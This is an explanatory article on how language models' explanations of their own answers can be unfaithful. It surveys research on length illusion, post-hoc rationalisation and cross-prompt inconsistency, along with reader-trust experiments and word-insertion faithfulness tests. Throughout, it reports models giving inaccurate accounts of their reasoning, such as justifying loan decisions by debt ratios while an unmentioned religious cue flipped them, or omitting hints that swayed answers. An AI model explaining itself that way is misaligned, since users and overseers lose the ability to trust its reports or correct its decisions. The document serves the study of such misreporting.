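# Length illusion, post-hoc coherence and cross-prompt inconsistency in language models' explanations of themselves

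## What is a language model's explanation of itself, and how can it fail?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. If a user then asks "Why did you answer that way?", the model's reply is a self-explanation, which is its own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, even if the user doesn't ask for it. That text is also a self-explanation when people read it as the reason for the answer.

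A language model can explain itself through step-by-step reasoning, a list of the input words that mattered most, or a statement of what would have changed its answer (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*). Suppose a model labels the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative. It may then write that "boring" was the decisive word, or that the label would have been positive if the review had said "great" instead. Both explanations are claims about how the model works and could be false.

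### How a model produces an explanation

For each token, a language model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates an explanation of its answer in the same way. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes this as "simply another execution of the language model". No component logs the computation behind the first answer and reads it back. If a prompt asks for an answer and an explanation together ("What is the capital of France? Explain your answer."), the request for an explanation can affect the answer, because the model processes the whole prompt together, but the explanation is still predicted text.

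MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, applied explicit rules. A rule-based system like this can display the rule it executed (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), but a language model has no such rule to display.

A language model can misdescribe how it did even a simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues hosted by the University of Oxford, recounts how Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps by which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which covered adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying.

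In their review, Barez and colleagues attribute such mismatches to these models running many computations in parallel. To solve 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously retrieve a memorised fact, place the numbers in the eight times table and compute the division. A written explanation presents one step after another, so it tends to describe one of these processes and leave out the others. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

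A model may still be able to report something true about its own workings despite lacking a built-in report, although Sarkar's title rules this out. The model produces later tokens using the internal values it computed for earlier ones, so it can draw on traces of the original computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey found what the paper calls a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Lindsey added a pattern of numbers representing a concept to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models could sometimes detect the change.

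Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to self-monitoring. They added a condition in which they left the internal activity alone and used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards the concept. Four openly available models still frequently reported tampering, which suggests that they were reacting to something unusual rather than to the tampering itself. Singh and colleagues had no access to the model that Lindsey tested, so their result weakens the case for self-monitoring but does not refute it. Barez and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that a model's access to its own computation is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. Even if a model can notice an implanted concept, it may not be able to state correctly why it gave a particular answer.

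### Explaining before the answer and after it

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) traces two terms to Camburu and colleagues (2018). In "predict-then-explain", the model answers first, so its explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though it might still correctly describe what did. In "explain-then-predict", the model writes its reasoning first, then predicts its answer from text that includes that reasoning. Such reasoning, now usually called a chain of thought, can influence the answer but is not guaranteed to.

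Siegel and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the answer causally depends on the written reasoning and whether that reasoning describes what decided the answer. Only reasoning written before the answer can affect it, but reasoning written before or after can describe what decided it. An answer can also depend on a chain of thought that describes its causes poorly. For example, a model might need its written steps to get through a long calculation, yet leave out the hint in the prompt that swayed the result. Some researchers regard the chain of thought as part of the computation itself when the problem is hard enough. The Oxford review reports this view and suggests judging it task by task.

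Users often cannot read a reasoning model's raw chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publicly reveal it. Users instead see a summary, or an explanation in the final reply, and either may differ from the reasoning that came before it.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the model's answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep such criteria apart, because an explanation method can do well on one and badly on another.

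Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation refers to white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures a physician, but the prediction is actually based on the day of the week of the appointment. Conversely, a faithful explanation can be unhelpful. A student who asks for 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and gains nothing from learning that the model had memorised the answer.

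Training pushes models towards plausible explanations. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, including the ways people justify things. Developers then often adjust them using human ratings of their replies. Raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent, but they cannot see the model's computation, so they cannot reward an explanation for matching it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this second stage may even make explanations less faithful.

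*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, rather than if it matches the model's inner process. The two definitions often agree, because an explanation that names the true deciding factor should help with prediction. But a summary that merely correlates with that factor might also help, and it would then be faithful only under the predictive definition.

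### An invented example: the refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant earns £31,000 a year, has held the same job for six years, owes a little on a credit card and asks to borrow £8,000. The model rejects the application. It approves the application if the bank changes only the postcode, but still rejects it if the bank keeps the postcode and raises the income to £40,000. So the postcode was the main reason for the rejection. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind an intervention, and the altered application a counterfactual.

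A loan officer asks the model why it refused. Here are three ways for the reply to go wrong.

**Length illusion** is the impression that a longer explanation discloses more of what decided the answer when it does not. Suppose the model writes 500 words about income, length of employment, the card balance, the size and term of the loan, interest rates and the cost of living, but never mentions the postcode. The officer assumes that such a full account must have covered whatever mattered. The nearest research term is verbosity, which Siegel and colleagues use for how much an explanation mentions. But verbosity is a property of the text and need not mislead anyone. A longer reply might have included the postcode, which would have made the extra length useful.

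**Post-hoc coherence**, which many papers call post-hoc rationalisation, is an orderly justification composed to fit an answer that was reached in some other way. Suppose a model explains in three sentences why it refused a loan application. It says that the applicant earns £31,000, that repayments on top of existing commitments would take too large a share of that, and that the application therefore fails on affordability. Each step follows from the last, so the income appears to have led to the refusal, even though it did not. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) gives a typical case, in which a model guesses during its internal reasoning and then presents the answer to the user as the product of careful derivation.

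A post-hoc justification can appear before the answer if something else had already determined that answer. Experiments that plant a biasing cue in the prompt have produced chains of thought like this. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares post-hoc justification to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they did, and cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that healthy people also invent reasons for their choices.

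**Cross-prompt inconsistency** means differences in the reasons a model gives for the same decision when only the prompt changes. For example, the officer asks, "Why did you refuse this application?" and the model cites income. A colleague submits the same application and asks, "Please give the main reason for the refusal." The decision is the same, but the model now cites the card balance. Papers discuss this as inconsistency or prompt sensitivity. It is easy to confuse with randomness, since Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model's explanations can vary between runs even on identical input. They treat sensitivity to the prompt, which can extend to spacing and punctuation, as a separate source of variation. To tell whether the wording caused the difference, the bank would have to ask the model each version of the question several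 times.

The three failures call for different evidence. Detecting length illusion requires measuring what readers believe after reading an explanation and checking what the text discloses. Post-hoc coherence concerns how the model reached its answer, which rereading the explanation cannot reveal. The bank discovered the postcode's role only by changing the postcode. Detecting cross-prompt inconsistency requires comparing two or more explanations. An inconsistency does not show that either reply is simply false, because income and the card balance might both have played a small part, which would make both replies incomplete. Consistency also proves little, because a model that cited income every time would still be wrong about the postcode.

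One explanation can show all three failures. The 500-word reply could justify the refusal entirely by affordability, even though the postcode had already determined it, and the model could give a different justification as soon as the officer rephrased the question. Fixing one failure would leave the others in place. If the bank capped replies at fifty words, the explanation would be shorter but still a rationalisation.

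Real models can behave much like the invented one. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but in the approval it found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion.

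Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. Some flips will be due to chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether flips in one direction outnumbered those in the other. The effect is far smaller than the postcode's in the invented case, so religion tipped few decisions. Reading the explanations would still not have revealed the effect.

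### Why it matters

Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as showing how the model works. For the Oxford review, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, and had GPT-4o sort them using the most relevant passages of each. In 244 of the papers (about 24%), researchers built a system or dataset around chain of thought and presented it as making the result interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm, at 38% for medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and 63% for autonomous vehicles (17 of 27). For law it was one of four papers, too small a sample to support a conclusion.

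These numbers are rough, because Barez and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o on 83% of the 100 papers they sorted by hand, and 27 papers make a small sample. The count also covers what researchers wrote about their systems, not how hospitals or carmakers use them. Still, it shows that the assumption was common two years after published experiments had cast doubt on it, and the monthly figures showed no clear decline.

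Wrong explanations lead people to fix the wrong thing. A hypothetical example in the review is a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the text will look for the fault in the wrong place. Similarly, the refused applicant who is told that income was the problem might find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again. An auditor checking the bank for discrimination by neighbourhood would find no sign of it in the explanations.

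The review also sets out a reasonable reply. A model may reach a correct diagnosis by matching the case to similar ones from its training, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument, and if it is good, the diagnosis stands however the model reached it. This helps readers who want to know whether an answer is right and can test the argument independently, but not the loan applicant, who wants to know what determined the decision.

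## Why do longer explanations persuade people?

The loan officer in the invented example assumed a 500-word refusal was a full account because it seemed too thorough to have left anything out. Several research groups have tested how real readers respond to models' explanations, but most measured whether people trusted the model's answer, not whether they thought the explanation was complete. Most of the results are therefore only indirect evidence about the length illusion.

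### More confidence, no better judgement

A reader's confidence in a model's answers is poorly *calibrated* if it is too high or too low overall. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers she rates as 70% likely to be right are right. Her confidence shows poor *discrimination* if it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A reader who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, when the model is right 55% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

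Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models chose their answers before explaining them.

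Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the confidence estimates into bands and averaging the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across bands, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. They measured discrimination as the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

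In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Their discrimination scores averaged 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The probabilities the models internally assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that readers could not get from the explanations. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence differed from the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

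The other 179 participants took part in the experiment on length. Steyvers and colleagues combined each of three lengths with each of three levels of expressed certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

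People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after a bare statement. The data fit a difference 25 times better than no difference for long against short explanations, and over 100 times better for short explanations against bare statements (these ratios are called Bayes factors). But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data fit no difference about four times better than a difference.

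A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, so these numbers do not show how much an extra hundred words raises readers' confidence. The stated certainty also affected readers' confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 at each step for all three models. Changing the stated certainty may therefore help correct that confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

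### When the model is wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether an answer came with an explanation. Each of 308 adults answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. When Theta gave no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. So many people probably agreed with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked tricky questions. Agreement rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so people's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, the share who were likely to ask one fell from 65% to 28%.

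Links to sources did more to reduce agreement with wrong answers. When people saw links and no explanation, they agreed with wrong answers 68% of the time, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Contradictions in an explanation also seemed to make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions could account for some of that gap. They also warn that readers may miss a contradiction in a long or technical text.

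*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation. Its participants were 125 high-school graduates, who were given problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. The study had five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

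| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

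Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. People who read the chain of thought accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more right ones. People who read arguments for both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference from the group that saw only the answer is about seven judgements.

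The chain of thought was probably the longest of these texts, but it helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, unlike the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that R1 wrote it before answering, so it may have contained visible doubts and false starts, while the older models' explanations came after their answers. The benefit may also depend on presentation. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting parts of a chain of thought helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

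Explanations can also distort people's view of their own performance. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test. An AI assistant that was right on half the problems showed each person either its answer alone, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or its full chain of thought followed by the answer. All three groups overestimated their own scores, and the group shown the full chain of thought overestimated them most.

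That group also scored worse than the answer-only group, but length may not be the cause. Its members used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5 and had to press a button to see the answer. Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group is more reliable because both used GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the assistant and enjoy using it more, but did not change their scores.

A much smaller experiment points to an ideal length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the responses. They estimated that a reader had a 54% chance of judging one of these seven correctly if it was medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long.

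This is very little evidence. There were only seven wrong responses, two or three per length. Each question came with a response of only one length, so the medium-length errors may just have been easier to spot. The 95% intervals also overlap: 36% to 71% for medium, 13% to 42% for short and 17% to 49% for long. "Long" meant at most 150 words. The result is no basis for choosing a word limit, but it is a reason to run a larger experiment in which the same question appears with responses of every length.

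### Would any text do?

If extra text persuades regardless of its content, an irrelevant explanation should work about as well as a real one. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They all saw the forecast and the data behind it. In some cases they also saw a written explanation of that forecast, and in others a placebo, an explanation of the forecast for a different week.

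The judges in this experiment were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the models that had written the explanations, not people. Their accuracy was 45% with no explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with the placebo, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively.

Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. Their data weakly support this. The placebo's effect was less than a tenth of a point and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051). Explanations had a larger effect when the researchers corrupted the input data to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges spotted 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one.

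Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to repeat the work with human readers. They cite related experiments by Shymanski and colleagues (2025) in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones, although satisfaction is not the same as confidence in an answer. The electricity explanations also described the forecasts of a separate, simpler program, so they were not self-explanations.

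### Why length might work

One proposed cause is that people can mistake the ease of reading fluent text for understanding. Fernandes and colleagues favour this account because, in their data, the link between explanation format and overestimation was mediated by how pleasant people found the assistant, not by how much they trusted it. This is a statistical pattern, though, and they did not vary how easy the text was to read.

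Ease is also an odd explanation for the effect of length, since longer texts usually take more work to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's wordy chains of thought as the most mentally demanding of the explanations they read. People can also enjoy an explanation more when it takes more effort. *Graphionale* (2026) compared reasoning drawn as a diagram with reasoning in prose. On visual puzzles, people found the diagrams more satisfying even though they took more effort, and their trust in the model became less well calibrated. On verbal problems, people liked the diagrams less but also over-trusted the model less.

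Longer explanations could instead persuade people because they take more effort to read. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) draws on earlier findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. A reader who faces a page of argument may accept the conclusion without checking it. None of these experiments tested that directly.

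Another proposed cause is that a page of step-by-step working looks like the product of hard thinking. Palod and colleagues speculate that chains of thought resemble what a human expert would write while solving a problem, so readers infer that the model has reasoned and must therefore be right.

Steyvers and colleagues prefer a simpler account, in which people read superficially and treat length as a cue to competence. They cite Goldberg and colleagues (2023), who found that people judged longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same. That study isolates the effect of length better than any of the experiments on language models, but it used reviews of scientific papers, not explanations by a model. Because people tend to like longer explanations, developers who train a model on human ratings may be teaching it to write them.

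The experiments do little to separate these causes. Steyvers and colleagues separated length from stated certainty, but their long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, and readers might sensibly give reasons some weight. To separate the causes, researchers would need to pad an explanation without adding reasons, rewrite the same reasons in harder prose, and tell some readers that the model had spent longer on the problem. Higher confidence after padding alone would suggest that readers use length as a cue, while lower confidence after reading harder prose would suggest that ease of reading matters.

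### Trusting the answer and believing the explanation

Steyvers and colleagues asked people whether the answer was right. Kim and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with it, and say they assume nothing about whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate their own scores. A long explanation could persuade a reader in all these senses because she finds the argument good, even if she doesn't believe it describes what determined the answer.

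The last column of the table above measures something closer to that belief. People were most likely to say that an explanation showed how the AI had reached its answer when the explanation was a one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards. They were least likely to say this about the chain of thought R1 produced before answering. They also found the summary more helpful than the full text. In the 2025 comparison of reasoning traces, people likewise rated R1's chains of thought lowest for faithfulness, below summaries and after-the-fact explanations of the same reasoning.

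These ratings are evidence against the length illusion, at least for raw chains of thought. But such texts are rambling and repetitive as well as long, and readers may dislike those flaws rather than the length. Length could still make a polished 500-word reply like the loan officer's more persuasive.

People are poor at working out a model's process from its text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took chains of thought for simple arithmetic problems. To find which earlier sentences a later one depended on, they deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite the later one after each deletion. They then asked 80 graduates to pick the sentence it had depended on from four options. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it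 was right only about 40% of the time.

In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not on the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint. The test is harsh, since deleting a sentence can change the model's next sentence without changing its answer, and it was reasonable for readers to look for the logical source. Still, the graduates could see very little of how the model used its own text.

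There is good evidence that length can raise trust in an answer, but it comes from older models and answers of about nine to 115 words. None of these experiments shows that adding words makes people think a model has disclosed more of what decided its answer. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving loan officers a refusal of either 50 or 500 words, neither of which mentions the postcode, and asking how likely it is that something unmentioned decided the case. If the officers who read 500 words were more certain that nothing was missing, that would be the length illusion. In general, though, readers who expect a longer explanation to disclose more are mistaken only if longer explanations do not disclose more.

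## Do longer explanations reveal more of what decided the answer?

To check this, researchers need cases in which they already know something that decided the answer. They can create such cases by changing the input, as the bank did with the postcode. The change may be a single added word or a note that reveals the answer. Researchers then see whether the model's explanation mentions the change.

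### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word-insertion test. A tester asks a model a question, adds one word and asks again. If random token sampling is turned off, any change in the answer must come from the added word, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

Siegel and colleagues give two examples from the openly available model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had to decide whether a short text implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one, the text described a teacher warning her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis was that she was trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model was almost certain that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model gave contradiction a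 probability of 97.2%. It explained that a warning to be quiet contradicts students exultantly enjoying the trip. This explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word.

The other text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the man was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that the text implied the man was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That reason is sensible, but a reader would not guess from it that adding "greyish" had changed the answer.

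Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on small models that they had trained on human explanations. For one combination of model and dataset, they found a word that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 59% of the questions. They warn against reading such figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. A question counts against the model if even one such word is found, so the figure depends partly on how thoroughly the tester searches.

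### Why counting mentions is not enough

The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get 100% by repeating the whole question in every explanation, but the reader then can't tell which words affected the answer.

Siegel and colleagues turn this objection into a definition by asking how well a model could score if the words it mentioned had no statistical connection to the words that affected its answers. They prove that such a model could get full marks on the simple score. This flaw matters especially for questions about length, because a longer explanation mentions more words of every kind, so it tends to score higher even if it is no better at picking out the words that mattered.

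Some researchers still use the simple version of the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts an explanation as unfaithful if it omits an inserted word that changed the answer, and draws no conclusion when the inserted word didn't change the answer.

The simple score leaves out the words that did not change the answer. If explanations mention the words that changed the answer more often than those that did not, the mentions carry information about what decided it. To measure this, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by Siegel and others, introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). The CCT is the correlation between how far each inserted word moved the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned the word. Inserting "exultantly" moved about 97% of the probability from one answer to another, so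 its effect was about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The CCT requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies do not always release. Siegel and colleagues simplified it into the phi-CCT, which records only whether each inserted word changed the answer, not how large its effect was. The score is the correlation, which statisticians call phi, between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and about 0 if mentions are unrelated to effects. Repeating the whole question no longer raises the score, because the model then mentions words that had no effect as often as words that changed the answer.

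Dropping the probabilities changes little. Across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, the phi-CCT, which leaves them out, accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores. The simple count of mentions accounted for 9%, so it measured something quite different.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester inserts 200 words into prompts, one at a time, and 40 of them change the model's answer (the numbers are invented). The tester runs the test twice, asking first for concise explanations and then for comprehensive ones. The same 40 words change the answer both times, because the model answers before it explains.

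| | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words mentioned (of 40) | 12 | 28 |
| Other words mentioned (of 160) | 8 | 64 |
| Hit rate | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Share of mentioned words that changed the answer | 60% | 30% |
| Share of unmentioned words that changed the answer | 16% | 11% |

The hit rate is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, which is also the simple score. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other words that they mention. To calculate phi, call the number of answer-changing words that were mentioned *a* and the number left out *b*. Among the words that changed nothing, call the number mentioned *c* and the number left out *d*. Then

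phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

For the concise explanations, this is (12 × 152 − 28 × 8) / √(40 × 160 × 20 × 180) = 1,600 / 4,800 ≈ 0.33. For the comprehensive ones, it is 1,920 / 7,974 ≈ 0.24.

The longer explanations mention more than twice as many of the inserted words that changed the answer, yet they score lower. When a concise explanation mentions an inserted word, there is a 60% chance that the word changed the answer (last two rows). With a comprehensive explanation the chance is 30%, not far above the 20% for all inserted words.

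A word left out of a comprehensive explanation has an 11% chance of having changed the answer, compared with 16% for a word left out of a concise one. A loan officer would therefore have some reason, but not much, to take a long explanation as a sign that nothing important is missing.

Phi also depends on how often the inserted words change the answer, which has nothing to do with the explanations. The formula can be rewritten as

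phi = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × √[p(1 − p) / m(1 − m)],

where *p* is the share of inserted words that change the answer and *m* is the share that the explanations mention. The first part is actually larger for the comprehensive explanations, at 0.30 against 0.25. They lose on the second part, because they mention 46% of the words when only 20% mattered.

If 160 of the 200 words had changed the answer, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, phi would be 0.23 for the concise explanations and 0.25 for the comprehensive ones, which reverses the ranking. With the original 40, the concise explanations score higher partly because answer changes are fairly rare, so false alarms lower phi more. A low phi for long explanations is therefore weak evidence that they are worse at identifying what mattered.

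### What happens when real models write more

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Forty-one of the models were trained to follow instructions, and the other 34 were the raw versions that only continue text. The questions came from three datasets. One contains pairs of sentences like the museum example, another has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and in the third the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense.

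For each dataset, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs and had a model rate how natural the results were. They kept the most natural 5%, which left 20,000 insertions per dataset. They asked the instruction-following models for explanations that were "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", or gave no instruction about length. They also varied whether the model explained before or after answering, and whether the prompt included example explanations written by people.

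Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct looked more faithful on both the CCT and the phi-CCT when it wrote concisely. But answer changes were rare here too. Only about 280 of the 20,000 insertions into the common-sense sentences (1.4%) changed the model's answer. At that frequency, the invented rates in the table above would give a phi of 0.13 for the concise explanations and 0.07 for the comprehensive ones, even though the comprehensive ones have the larger gap between hits and false alarms.

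The researchers therefore devised a measure that does not depend on how common answer changes are. For each model, they plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each of the five length settings. They add the two points that any model could reach by mentioning nothing or everything, then draw the outer boundary of all the points and measure the area beneath it, which they call F-AUROC. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if the model can mention every decisive word and no others. In the invented example, the concise setting alone would give 0.63, the comprehensive setting alone 0.65, and the two together 0.69, so a model scores higher if its explanations are useful at more than one length.

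On such a plot, asking for more detail mostly moves a model along a single trade-off, where it mentions more of the words that affected its answer but also more of those that didn't. Training a model to follow instructions lets users choose where it sits on that trade-off, but Siegel and colleagues found no clear sign that this training improves the trade-off.

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones, which means they could mention more of the words that mattered at a given rate of false alarms. F-AUROC also rose with task accuracy, and tracked it more closely than the other measures did.

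This may only show that larger, more capable models react to more sensible things, not that they are better at reporting on themselves. If only words like "exultantly" change a model's answer, and words like "greyish" no longer do, then an ordinary human-sounding explanation will mention the decisive word without any special insight into the model. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge something similar, noting that on common-sense tasks, plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict for an accurate model. They can conflict in other cases, such as a loan decision that depends on a postcode.

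### The limits of single words

An explanation can mention a word without admitting that the word affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues count a word as mentioned if it, or another form of it, appears anywhere in the explanation. The museum explanation passed because it contained "exultantly", and it would also have passed if it had used the word while giving a different reason for the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that an illogical explanation could score well if it happened to contain the right words. The test can also record an omission when the explanation expresses the same idea in a different word, such as calling a building "drab" when the inserted word is "greyish".

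Many of the inserted words also make odd sentences. After manual checks, Siegel and colleagues judged that even the most natural 20% of insertions included many highly unnatural ones, so they kept only the most natural 5%. A model that changes its answer because of a strange adjective may have been close to changing it anyway. If so, most of the reasons for its answer lay in the rest of the sentence, and an explanation that leaves out the adjective could still describe those reasons correctly.

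The test also covers only words that the tester adds. It does not show whether an explanation reports the influence of facts already in the question, such as an applicant's income, or of facts that matter only in combination. The added words are all adjectives and adverbs, so a model could score well by mentioning the adjectives and adverbs that matter and ignoring everything else. This is a concern for anyone who uses these scores as a training reward.

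### Giving away the answer

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a much stronger intervention in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. They compare this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. If the student used the note but left it out of the written justification, that account would be unfaithful.

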